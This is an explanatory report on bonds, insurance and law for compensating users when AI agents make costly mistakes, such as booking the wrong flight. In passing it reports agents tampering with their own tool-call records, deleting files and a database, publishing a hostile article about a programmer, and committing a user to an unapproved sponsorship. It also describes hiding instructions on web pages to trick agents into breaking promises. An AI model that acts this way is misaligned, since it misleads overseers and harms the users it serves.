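Open exposure is the most the provider could still owe on unsettled claims. With a $10,000 bond and a $1,000 maximum payout, the agent can keep working while nine claims for the full amount are open. With ten open, it has to stop until a claim settles or the provider adds money.

The size of the bond therefore depends on how fast claims settle. If an agent books 1,000 flights a day and gets 2% of them wrong, it generates 20 new claims a day. If each claim pays $300 and takes ten days to settle, about 200 are open at any time, and the provider has to lock up $60,300, which covers those claims and one more. If each takes two days, $12,300 is enough.

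Recourse lets a claim take the quick route, without an arbitrator, only if an outside party such as the database's host has signed the receipt, or if anyone can check the receipt independently. If only the provider's own software has signed it, the claim goes to arbitration. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse on a real database program and two other tools, but they ran everything on one machine, so all the receipts were of this weaker kind. They have not yet shown the quick route working with a receipt from a real hosting company.

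### How much harm remained in the simulation

The main results come from synthetic data. Bindschaedler and colleagues generated a sequence of database actions, inserted failures, and compared several ways of handling them. They measured harm in units based on deleted rows.

| Method | Harm done | Repaired | Paid by the provider | Uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
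| Repair only | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Escrow run by one company | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

Across ten random variations of the simulation, recourse reduced customers' uncompensated harm by an average of 49.8% compared with repair alone, with a margin of error of 12.6 percentage points.

Payments account for less than half of that improvement. They covered 1,198 units of harm, while Recourse prevented 1,332 by refusing some actions that the repair-only system allowed. After repairs, 3,668 units remained under Recourse, compared with 3,967 under human approval. Payments moved 1,198 of those 3,668 units from customers to the provider without reducing the total. Customers therefore bear much less harm under Recourse than under human approval, but the combined harm to customers and provider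 is only about 8% lower.

The comparison with human approval is also rather artificial. The approval rate was set at 60%, and 58% of the harm got through, so the simulated reviewer did barely better than one who rejected 40% of actions at random. Real users approve a much larger share of actions. If they caught only 13.6% of the harm, the same share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers caught, about 5,870 units would get through.

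But the simulation also gave the human reviewer no repair tools. Repair alone undid 26% of the harm. If it undid the same share of the harm the reviewer let through, about 2,900 units would remain, fewer than under Recourse. With a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, about 4,300 would remain. So a bond may be worse than a careful reviewer with good backups but better than a careless one.

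Escrow run by a single company did exactly as well as Recourse because it used the same payout rule and faced the same failures. The blockchain only helps customers who don't trust the company holding the money to pay if it loses a claim. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a trusted platform could do the job more simply. A user who bought the wrong flight through a well-known card company probably doesn't need a blockchain.

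### Missing challengers, bursts of claims and fees

Recourse relies on someone to challenge false claims. When the simulation combined inflated claims with no challenger, losses rose from 3,782 units to 18,853.

A challenger wins the claimant's bond if the claim is false and loses their own if it is true. If both bonds are $100 and checking the claim costs $10, a challenge is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 55% likely to be false. With $20 bonds, the threshold rises to 75%. With $10 bonds, a challenger can't profit even if the claim is certainly false. Small claims, such as one for a $40 airline fee, are therefore the least likely to be challenged. Requiring a smaller bond from challengers would help, but it would also make nuisance challenges cheaper.

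The provider has a much better reason to check because its own money is at stake. The worst case may be a provider that has gone out of business and left its bond behind.

Recourse takes its challenge procedure from UMA, a service the betting site Polymarket uses to settle bets on news events. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed outcomes on Polymarket, or about 1%. The low rate could mean almost all the proposals were right or few people checked them.

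The bond can also run out if many things go wrong at once. A bond of ten times the largest payout covered eight simultaneous failures in full but fell 2,983 units short with sixteen. This is a serious risk with AI agents because a bad update can give every customer the same bug on the same day. The bond condition may not stop the agent in time, since customers file claims only after they notice the damage. If sixteen customers each lost $1,000 and shared a $10,000 bond equally, each would get $625.

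Fees look like a problem too, but they may not be. At the blockchain prices that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, settling a claim costs $278 without a dispute and $309 with one, which is 28% to 31% of the $1,000 maximum payout. Nobody would pay that to recover $40. But Hua and colleagues paid only about half a cent to file a claim on the same blockchain, and at the price they paid, a whole Recourse settlement would cost a few cents. (Neither figure includes the arbitrator's fee, which could be much higher.)

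### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues call their system *verifiable agent insurance*, although it has no insurer and no premiums. The provider puts up its own money, as in Recourse. But while Recourse pays for the loss measured after a repair, verifiable agent insurance pays a fixed amount whenever the agent breaks a promise, regardless of how much harm that did.

1. The provider writes a promise as a rule that a program can check. For example, an email assistant may write only to people on a certain list. The provider sets the payout, deposits a reserve, and registers the rule on a blockchain so that it can't quietly change it later.
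2. As the agent works, a recorder logs each tool call (each time the agent uses something like email or a payment service). After every entry it sends the user a signed hash of the log so far, and it regularly puts hashes on the blockchain. The provider keeps the log itself, which may contain private data.
3. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and posts a bond.
4. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier. If it sends nothing, or if the log doesn't match the hashes, the user wins.
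5. The verifier runs the rule on the log. If the agent broke the promise, the user gets the payout and the bond back. Otherwise, the provider keeps the user's bond.

The three-day rule is a good idea because the company that would have to pay holds the evidence. The signed hashes matter too, because either the provider or the agent might tamper with the log. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research of an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned.

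In two test claims, the provider deleted the forbidden action from its log before any hash reached the blockchain. The claim succeeded only when the user had a signed hash. The system also assumes that the provider installed the recorder properly, so a provider could avoid liability by leaving one tool unrecorded.

A flight booked for Saturday instead of the date the user approved would pass the ready-made rule for payments, which checks only the merchant and the amount. A custom rule could compare the two dates, if the log contained both as data. But the user has to file a claim within thirty days after the provider commits the session's final log, so someone who booked two months ahead and noticed the mistake at the airport would be too late.

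### Violations it caught and false alarms

Hua and colleagues tested the system on three sets of simulated tasks. In 709 runs, the agent broke at least one rule or gave in to a planted attack. The system detected 63.6% of these runs with the agents' existing logs and 79.8% with better ones. Of the 298 runs without a violation, it raised false alarms in 6.7% with the existing logs and 7.4% with the better ones.

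| Tasks | Runs with violations | Detected | Detected with better logging | False alarms with better logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (everyday tasks with planted attacks) | 427 | 93.4% | not retested | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench (airline and retail customer service) | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 22 of 298 |

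The overall rates are high mostly because of AgentDojo, where a typical violation is easy to see, such as a payment to an unlisted account. The customer-service tasks are closer to booking a flight, and the system at first missed more than four in five of their violations. Many of the rules required consent, which customers gave in ordinary conversation. Detection improved mainly because the researchers added a tool that recorded the customer's approval of each exact change.

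The labels for the customer-service and office tasks are also imperfect. Three AI models voted on whether each run contained a violation, and the result matched the human annotators' judgment in 27 of 30 sampled customer-service runs and 24 of 30 sampled office runs.

Of the 22 false alarms, 15 came from information that existed only in free text. In one case, the user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address, but the rule flagged the email because the address wasn't on the structured list. The other seven false alarms came from ambiguous rules.

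Violations should be much rarer in real use than in these tests, so even a 6.7% false alarm rate could mean that most flagged sessions are false alarms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 sessions contain a violation. At the original rates, the system would flag 127 of them, along with about 657 sessions in which the agent did nothing wrong. A user who notices that a harmless email technically breaks the rule can claim for it, and the verifier will confirm the violation. If every user with a flagged session claimed, about five payouts in six would go to people whose agent had behaved properly. A provider would need to fix most of these false alarms before it could afford to make the promise.

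### How large the payout has to be

Suppose each violation does $100 of harm, and the verifier detects a share *d* of violations. If the payout is *P*, the provider pays an average of d × P per violation. To make the provider bear the full harm, d × P has to equal $100, so

P = $100 / d.

That gives about $157 at a detection rate of 63.6% and $125 at 79.8%. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) apply the same reasoning to courts in *Punitive Damages*. They argue that damages should ordinarily exceed the harm only when the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

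The calculation assumes that users claim for every violation the verifier could detect. If they notice and report only half, the payouts have to double, to about $314 and $251.

The right payout also depends heavily on the type of task. At customer service detection rates, it would be $559 with the original logs and $167 with better ones, so improving the logs would make a meaningful promise to the user much cheaper to offer.

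A fixed payout discourages the provider from improving its logs, because the provider would pay more if the logs revealed more violations. If the payout is $157 and the logs reveal only 17.9% of violations, the provider pays an average of $28 for each $100 of harm. Whoever sets the payout should therefore also set a logging standard, or base the payout on how well that provider's logs reveal violations. Hua and colleagues let the provider choose both the payout and the reserve, and leave open how to price them.

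### Provoked violations and drained reserves

A user who receives $157 for a violation that does $100 of harm gains $57. A user who sets up a fake task and suffers no harm keeps the whole $157. This gives users a reason to provoke violations, for example by hiding an instruction on a web page that tells the agent to email a stranger. The claimant's bond doesn't deter them, because the claim is true.

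Hua and colleagues accept this because they argue that an agent should keep its promises even when someone tries to trick it. That is reasonable for a promise about security, but less reasonable when a user deliberately writes "next Friday" to a travel agent, hoping it will misunderstand. The system pays at most once per promise in each session, but the user can start another session and try again.

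Lowering the payout to $100 would reduce the temptation, but the provider would then pay too little on average. A possible compromise is to charge the provider $157, give the user $100 and put the remaining $57 into a fund for other victims. The user would then no longer profit from genuine losses but could still profit from fake ones.

The reserve can also run out. In an example from Hua and colleagues, a provider deposits 1 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and promises to pay 0.1 ETH per violation, so ten successful claims empty the reserve. Later claimants have to wait until someone adds money.

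A dishonest provider could empty the reserve before real users file their claims. If it knows a reliable way to make its agent break the promise, it can do so in its own sessions and collect the payouts. Users can check the reserve before they start, but the provider can still drain it afterwards. Hua and colleagues argue that this works only once, because everyone can see the empty reserve and the provider loses its reputation.

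Reputation may be a weak deterrent for agents on a blockchain. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a system that lets agents register an identity and collect reviews on three blockchains. Depending on the blockchain, they flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. Posting a review typically cost less than six cents. A record of paid claims would be harder to fake than a review, but a provider with a bad record could still start again under a new name.

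### Who judges a disputed claim

Claims are easy to judge in verifiable agent insurance because the same log and the same rule always give the same answer. Users still have to trust the verifier to run the check honestly. Hua and colleagues suggest that the provider could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the check was done correctly without revealing the log.

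Other claims need a judge who can weigh evidence. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes panels of human experts or AI agents. Recourse uses UMA for claims that receipts can settle. For the rest, it uses a standard that works with arbitration services such as Kleros. Under Kleros's rules, the loser's deposit covers the winner's fee, which discourages frivolous challenges. But in one simulation of Recourse, dishonest challengers colluded and got 58% of valid claims rejected.

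On Polymarket, UMA sends disputed outcomes to a vote of its token holders. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a March 2025 bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The market, which had about $7 million in trading volume, settled as "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed. They warn that this process has no independent check if someone manipulates the vote.

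*SoK* (2025), an academic survey of such markets, found that UMA's five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes. It also points out that voters have an incentive to side with the majority even when the majority is wrong.

Vote rigging is unlikely over a $300 flight, so cost is the bigger problem for small claims. Liu and colleagues propose a system in which voters risk a deposit and anyone can appeal to a trusted reviewer. Using past Polymarket data and their baseline assumptions, they estimate that 99% of the markets their system accepted would each need at most about $120 in rewards to get enough people to check the evidence. Paying $120 would be trivial for a $7 million market, but it would be 40% of the value of the flight.

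An AI judge would be much cheaper. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five language models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the best one agreed with UMA's final ruling 89.58% of the time. However, UMA's rulings are sometimes wrong, and repeating a wrong ruling would have raised a model's score. An AI judge ruling on a claim about an agent would also have to weigh evidence that one side had written to persuade it.

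The parties should choose a judge before anything goes wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance for high-value commitments. A travel agent's terms could say that the card company decides, that it compares the ticket with the approval record, and that the user can claim until a week after the flight, which would also fix the thirty-day problem.

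### Promises too vague to check

Verifiable agent insurance works for a promise such as "never send money to account 183509" but not for "never send money to people I don't like". Hua and colleagues checked whether their rules would have helped in nine real incidents. In one, an agent sent a stranger about $450,000 in tokens after a request for about $320, which a payment cap could have detected. In another, an agent deleted a user's files with a shell command. A rule could check whether the user had approved the command, but not which files it would delete. In a third, an agent published a hostile article about a programmer who had rejected its code, and no rule in the system could determine whether the article was defamatory.

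People have trouble with vague wording too. Wen and colleagues describe a market with over $200 million in trading volume on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that a $345 million market on peace with Iran got stuck in June 2026 over the word "permanent".

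Polymarket can explain its rules later. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications, most of them issued after the question was already on the blockchain. By contrast, verifiable agent insurance doesn't let a provider revise a registered promise. The provider therefore can't change the rules after a mistake, but a badly worded promise stays in force until the provider replaces it.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* handles matters of taste by having the parties pick an "expert" when they sign, such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. In the travel example, the expert rates hotels from photos and reviews, and the agent can book only those that score at least 7 out of 10. The first rating stands, so the agent can't ask again in the hope of a better score.

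This settles whether the agent kept to the contract, but the family may still dislike the hotel. A precise contract can also leave out something the user cares about, as when the mandate omitted Heathrow.

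## Insuring and pricing an agent's mistakes

A provider that posts its own bond has to lock up enough money for its worst week, and most of that money sits idle. An insurer can back many providers with a smaller shared reserve, because the providers are unlikely to all fail at once. But the insurer has to estimate how often each agent fails and decide what to charge.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

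In April 2026, *Quantifying Trust* proposed the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), which combines escrow, deposits and insurance. Its rules for a job depend on whether the agent gets control of the user's money before anyone can check the work.

In a *fee-only* job, such as making slides, the user risks only the fee. ARS holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator accepts the slides, and refunds the user if the evaluator rejects them.

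Booking a flight is a *fund-involving* job. Escrow can protect the agent's fee, but the $280 fare has to go to the airline before anyone can check the ticket. An *underwriter*, meaning a party that takes on a risk for a price, can cover the $280:

1. The provider asks for cover, and the underwriter refuses or sets its terms. These are a *premium*, which the user pays, and usually *collateral*, which is a deposit from the provider.
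2. The user pays the premium, and the provider locks up the collateral.
3. The system releases the $280. The agent buys the ticket and submits the receipt.
4. An evaluator compares the result with the signed agreement. If the agent failed in a way the policy covers, the provider loses its collateral, up to the amount of the loss, and the underwriter pays the rest.

A job can go uninsured if the underwriter refuses, the user finds the premium too high, or the provider won't risk the collateral. The job then stops unless a person, not the user's assistant agent, signs to accept the whole risk. So in ARS, consent is the fallback when compensation is unavailable.

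Users learn more from a request for this signature than from a routine prompt, especially if the provider has just declined to take on the financial risk of its own agent's mistakes. The form should therefore name whoever declined.

ARS still prompts the user even for covered jobs, because a person has to approve each premium. If the agent finds a cheap seat at 3 a.m., approving the premium is as inconvenient as approving the flight. A policy covering a whole month of bookings would suit such an agent better.

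ARS also sorts jobs by the money the agent receives, which can differ a lot from the harm it can do. *Quantifying Trust* treats tax filing as a fee-only job, although it warns that a filing error can lead to penalties and audits. Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The trouble came from a promise, so a rule based on money released in advance could have missed it.

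### What the cover would cost

ARS leaves prices to the underwriter, but *Quantifying Trust* tests it with a simple pricing model. *M* is the money at risk and *p* is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure. The share of the money that the provider must put up as collateral is

σ = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (p − m))).

This share is one half when p equals the midpoint *m*, and the steepness *s* determines how sharply it rises around that point. The other formulas are

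collateral = σ × M

fair premium = p × (1 − σ) × M

premium charged = fair premium × (1 + λ).

The fair premium equals the underwriter's average payout after it has used the collateral. The loading, *λ*, pays for running costs, reserves and profit.

Suppose $1,000 is at risk, the estimated chance of failure is 15%, the midpoint is 0.20 and the steepness is 10. Then σ is 0.378, so the provider puts up $377.54 as collateral. The fair premium on the remaining $622.46 is 15% of that amount, or $93.37, and a 20% loading raises it to $112.04. The user pays less than the $150 they would lose on average without insurance, because the provider's collateral covers part of the loss.

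The same formulas give some odd prices at other levels of risk:

| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral | Fair premium | Premium with 20% loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $141.85 | $17.16 | $20.60 |
| 15% | $377.54 | $93.37 | $112.04 |
| 20% | $500.00 | $100.00 | $120.00 |
| 30% | $731.06 | $80.68 | $96.82 |
| 50% | $952.57 | $23.71 | $28.46 |

An agent that fails half the time is cheaper for the user to insure than one that fails 15% of the time, because the provider of the first agent has to put up nearly the whole amount as collateral. A user who assumes a low premium means a safe agent could be badly wrong. The collateral is a better sign of safety, so the user should see it too.

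For the flight, with $300 at risk and a 2% chance of error, the fair premium is $5.15 and the loaded premium is $6.18. The average loss is $6, so a user who can easily absorb a $300 loss has no reason to buy the cover.

*Quantifying Trust* assumes that underwriters also make mistakes, missing some bad jobs and wrongly suspecting some good ones. If an underwriter misses no bad bookings but wrongly suspects 5% of the good ones, its estimated risk for the flight rises from 2% to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%, and the fair premium rises from $5.15 to $16.30. When an agent is reliable, the underwriter's false alarms can account for most of the premium.

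### A simulated insurance market

*Quantifying Trust* ran these rules on 5,000 simulated jobs. It drew the failure rates at random from an assumed distribution with an average of 15%, which was not meant to match real failure rates. Each user estimated the risk from a noisy record of 100 past jobs and bought cover if the premium was lower than the expected loss.

The simulation also assumed that providers would agree to post collateral 90% of the time when the amount was negligible and 10% of the time when it equalled the money at risk. If a provider refused, the user went ahead uncovered half the time and otherwise cancelled. In the $1,000 case, a user who wants cover would get it about 60% of the time, go ahead without it 20% of the time and cancel 20% of the time, though 85% of the cancelled jobs would have gone well.

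As the loading rose from 0 to 100%, the share of jobs that users insured fell from 44.6% to 12.6%. Compared with a market without underwriting, users' losses were 61% lower with no loading but only 24% lower with a 100% loading. The underwriter ended $1,412 in debt with no loading and $3,419 ahead with a 10% loading. Its best result was $9,431, at a 60% loading.

The reductions in users' losses look better than they are because they don't count the premiums users paid. At a fair premium, users as a group pay in about as much as the underwriter pays out, so their real gain comes from the providers' collateral and from cancelled jobs that would have failed. (Individual users also gain certainty, which the simulation doesn't value.)

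The insolvency at zero loading seems to be bad luck. The underwriter knew the exact risk of every job in this test, so it would break even on average with a fair premium, and another random run could have left it with a small profit. A real insurer would still need some loading to pay its staff and survive a bad year.

In another test, the underwriter missed every bad job, so it always estimated the risk as zero and offered cover for free. Users chose this cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost $67,483. When the underwriter badly underestimated the risk, users' losses fell by as much as 91%, but only because simulated underwriters keep paying after they run out of money. In a real market, an insurer that sells a cheap and popular policy may be about to fail.

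Pricing an agent's mistakes realistically requires data on how often agents actually fail. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to estimate losses from agents' observed behavior, where they work and how much their customers have at stake. It also notes that cyber insurers have long worked with sparse records of past incidents.

### What insurers sell at the end of 2026

The dedicated AI policies now on sale mostly protect businesses that use AI, rather than a person making one purchase. In November 2026, the US insurer Cowbell announced one of the most relevant policies for small and medium-sized firms. It will be available from January 1, 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy pays after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval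 or producing inaccurate output.

The policy may cover money that the business can't recover after an unapproved action, and the usage charges an agent runs up when it gets stuck in a loop. It may also cover claims by other people, including some for injury or property damage. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misreads approval statuses and pays some suppliers twice without human sign-off. One supplier goes into liquidation, so part of the money can't be recovered. In another example, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns using outdated rates, and the clients sue over the penalties. ARS treats tax filing as a fee-only job, which leaves out this kind of harm.

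Acting without required approval counts as an incident, so a firm that makes its agent ask first has a clearer claim when the agent doesn't ask. A firm that lets its agent act freely has to show that something else went wrong, such as an inaccurate output.

Armilla, which sells AI insurance backed by the Lloyd's of London market, offers larger policies. In January, it announced a limit of $25 million per organisation (Armilla AI, 2026). The policy covers claims over an agent's incorrect decisions, improper use of tools and failures to escalate a problem correctly. It also covers other people's financial losses from AI errors.

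According to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*, Armilla's first policy would have paid for a discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented, but only if the bot had performed significantly below expectations. Under a test like that, a travel company whose agent gets the expected 2% of flights wrong would have no claim, but it probably would have one if a bad update raised the error rate to 10%.

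Testudo, another Lloyd's-backed company, planned to insure firms that use other companies' AI systems but not the developers that sell them, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Testudo reasoned that developers already have errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes.

### What ordinary policies leave out

Before these products existed, a firm might have relied on "silent" cover, meaning a general policy that didn't mention AI and so didn't exclude it. According to the law firm Fenwick, cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI, and technology errors and omissions policies could cover software failures. Insurers are now adding terms that explicitly cover AI or, more often, exclude it.

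The best-known exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for US insurers. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add three of its forms to general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each one removes:

| Form | Harm it excludes when generative AI causes it |
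|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed operations cover |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation. Under the wording in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), a firm whose policy includes CG 40 48 couldn't claim if its agent published a defamatory article, as one agent allegedly did about the programmer who rejected its code. The forms define generative AI broadly enough to include an agent built on a language model.

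These forms make little difference in the case of the wrong flight, because losing $300 is neither an injury nor property damage. An exclusion from the insurer Berkley matters more. It applies to errors and omissions policies and to two kinds of policy that protect company managers and trustees, and it rules out claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". A travel company with this exclusion probably couldn't claim for any of its agent's booking mistakes.

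It isn't clear how many businesses have lost cover. In July, an executive at Verisk, which owns ISO, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the ISO forms he had helped write. Testudo's co-founder predicted that 95% of insurers would use the forms immediately, but his company sells alternative cover.

Cyber insurance has a different gap, because it might not pay when there is no attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that cyber policies are designed for losses caused by an intruder, whereas the agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid access token. A cyber policy that does cover AI may set a much lower limit for it, such as $500,000 in a $5 million policy.

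*As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing the wording of their cyber policies. Beazley has since added explicit cover for earnings lost when a firm has to shut down an AI system, according to *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (Business Quarter, 2026).

A firm with several insurance policies may still struggle to find one that pays for an agent's mistake. According to a report that the insurer AXA XL helped write, four kinds of AI loss involve different policies, but Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the report doesn't specify which policy pays for which loss. The firm and the agent's developer may also blame each other. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* gives the example of a developer who replies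 that the customer set the agent up wrongly.

### Providers too poor to pay

Steven Shavell named the *judgment-proof problem* in a 1986 article. The problem is that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to prevent it or insure against it.

Suppose a travel startup has $100,000 in assets, and its agent has a 1% chance this year of a fault that would cost customers $1 million. The expected harm is $10,000, but the startup can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $1,000. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $5,000 on tests that would find the fault. Nor does it have a financial reason to pay a fair premium of $10,000 for full insurance, since most of that premium would protect its customers.

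A large company can demand proof of insurance before it signs a contract, but few people will ask for it when booking a $300 flight. If insurance is voluntary, the providers whose customers need it most may therefore not buy it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) raises a similar concern about voluntary audits, which developers short of cash might skip.

Collateral helps because the provider has to post it before the job. In ARS, a startup that can't raise $377.54 can take the $1,000 job only without coverage, and only if the user signs. A law could make insurance compulsory, which would matter most for strangers, who have no chance to ask for it.

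The insurer may also be unable to pay. Bacudo reports that Cowbell will sell its policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which allows more freedom over wording and prices. But if a non-admitted insurer fails, state guarantee funds generally don't pay its customers' claims.

### Less care after buying insurance

Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Economists call this *moral hazard*. ARS limits it by making the provider risk its own collateral, but the provider still bears only part of the loss.

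Suppose the provider in the $1,000 case could cut its agent's chance of failure from 15% to 10%. This would prevent an average of $50 in losses per job. Who gets the $50 depends on whether the underwriter notices the improvement and changes its terms. Ignoring the loading, the savings are:

| | Terms stay the same | Terms follow the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | $18.88 | $29.74 |
| User | $0 | $20.26 |
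| Underwriter | $31.12 | $0 |
| Total | $50.00 | $50.00 |

If the improvement costs the provider $25 per job, it is worth making, but the provider gains only if the insurer adjusts its terms. An insurer that wants safer agents has to monitor how they behave and reward providers that improve them.

Several insurers say they will consider how safely a customer runs its AI. Cowbell looks at how well a firm monitors its AI tools, how much authority they have and what controls apply. The startup AIUC combines safety standards, audits that try to make agents fail, and insurance priced by how safe the agent is, according to Fortune (2025). Another startup, Harbor, wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block their bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, as Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports. Testudo, by contrast, promised customers a policy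 without invasive audits. Such a policy is easier to sell, but the insurer learns less about which customers are careless.

Better monitoring may not be enough for every kind of risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines how insurers' efforts to reduce losses vary with the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the market. For the most advanced AI systems, it argues for a narrow but strict insurance requirement over a broad and permissive one.

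Another remedy is a fixed payout, as in verifiable agent insurance. If the insurer always pays $300 for a wrong booking, the customer still has a reason to get $240 back from the airline, because the refund doesn't reduce the payout. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that payouts tied to an index, which work similarly, may not match the customer's actual loss.

### One faulty model, many claims

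Insurance works best when failures are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 travel companies, and each has a 2% chance per year of a $50,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, or $1 million. In more than 99 years out of 100, it will receive no more than 33 claims, or $1.65 million.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the 2% is the chance of a bad update that hits them all. In most years the insurer pays nothing, but in one year out of 50 it owes $50 million. The fair premium is still $1,000 per company, but the insurer needs about thirty times as much money in reserve for a bad year, and keeping that money available is expensive.

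*Quantifying Trust* doesn't test correlated failures, because each job in its simulation fails independently. The average job was worth about $112, and the underwriter's highest final balance would have covered only 84 failures of that size without collateral.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that AI agents share models from a few developers, which could cause many losses at once, and that their abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability. It expects that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates on work such as incident records and models of large-scale failures. For the most extreme risks, it suggests that developers might insure each other or governments might provide a backstop.

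Even small mistakes can add up to more than a policy covers. If a bad update made one company's agent book Saturday instead of Friday for 100,000 users, and each user lost $300, the total loss would be $30 million. A $25 million policy would leave the provider to cover the remaining $5 million, which it might not have.

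## Who pays when a purchasing agent buys the wrong thing

Most people who let an agent book a flight have no bond or insurance policy covering its mistakes. If the agent buys the $280 Saturday ticket and nobody has promised to cover the loss, contract law, payment rules and the companies' terms determine who pays. The airline already has the money and has done nothing wrong, since it sold the ticket the agent asked for.

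Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes some agent purchases as "authorized, delivered, and wrong". In one example, an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend, then accepts a counteroffer in which the airline has removed the checked bags without pointing it out. Wagman argues that no rule currently decides who should bear such a loss. That seems right about the final split between user and provider, but under existing rules the user is usually out of pocket first.

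### Authority, and why software doesn't have it

Suppose the user had asked a human assistant to book the flight. Agency law would then ask what authority the assistant had.

*Actual authority* covers whatever the assistant reasonably believes the user wants, given what the user has said and done. An instruction to book a flight for "Friday, at most $300" doesn't authorize a Saturday flight. But "next Friday" might authorize a flight on either of two Fridays, because the assistant's reading only has to be reasonable.

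*Apparent authority* depends on what the user has led the airline to believe. If this assistant has booked the user's flights with the airline for years, the airline can reasonably assume that the Saturday booking is authorised too. The user then has to honour the booking but can recover the loss from the assistant, who disobeyed.

*Ratification* is approval after the fact. A user who learns about the mistake and takes the Saturday flight anyway has ratified the booking, which is then treated as if it had been authorised from the start. The user must know the important facts, so a user who hasn't noticed the date hasn't ratified the booking. The user also can't ratify only part of a transaction, for instance by keeping a cheap outbound flight and rejecting the return leg of the same booking.

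The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, reserves the role of agent for persons, including companies, and treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports a similar analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, in which an AI wallet can't own property or owe money, so a court has to attribute its transactions to a user, developer, platform or other legal party.

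If the agent is only an instrument, the airline can argue that the user bought the Saturday ticket, much as if the user had clicked the wrong date. US law gives that argument some support. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it binds.

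The user could argue that a purchase against explicit instructions isn't attributable to them. That is reasonable, but the user chose the program and gave it a way to pay. The law on mistakes probably won't help either. A buyer can generally escape a one-sided mistake only if the seller had reason to know about it or if enforcing the sale would be unconscionable. A Saturday flight for $280 looks ordinary.

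A user who replaces a human assistant with an AI agent also loses the person who would have had to repay the $280. The provider is the obvious party to seek repayment from instead, but what it owes the user depends on its terms and general consumer law, not on the settled duties of a human agent.

### Card and bank payments in the United States

Even a user who is bound to the airline might hope to get the money back from the bank. The relevant federal rules are Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for debit cards and bank transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both with an official commentary.

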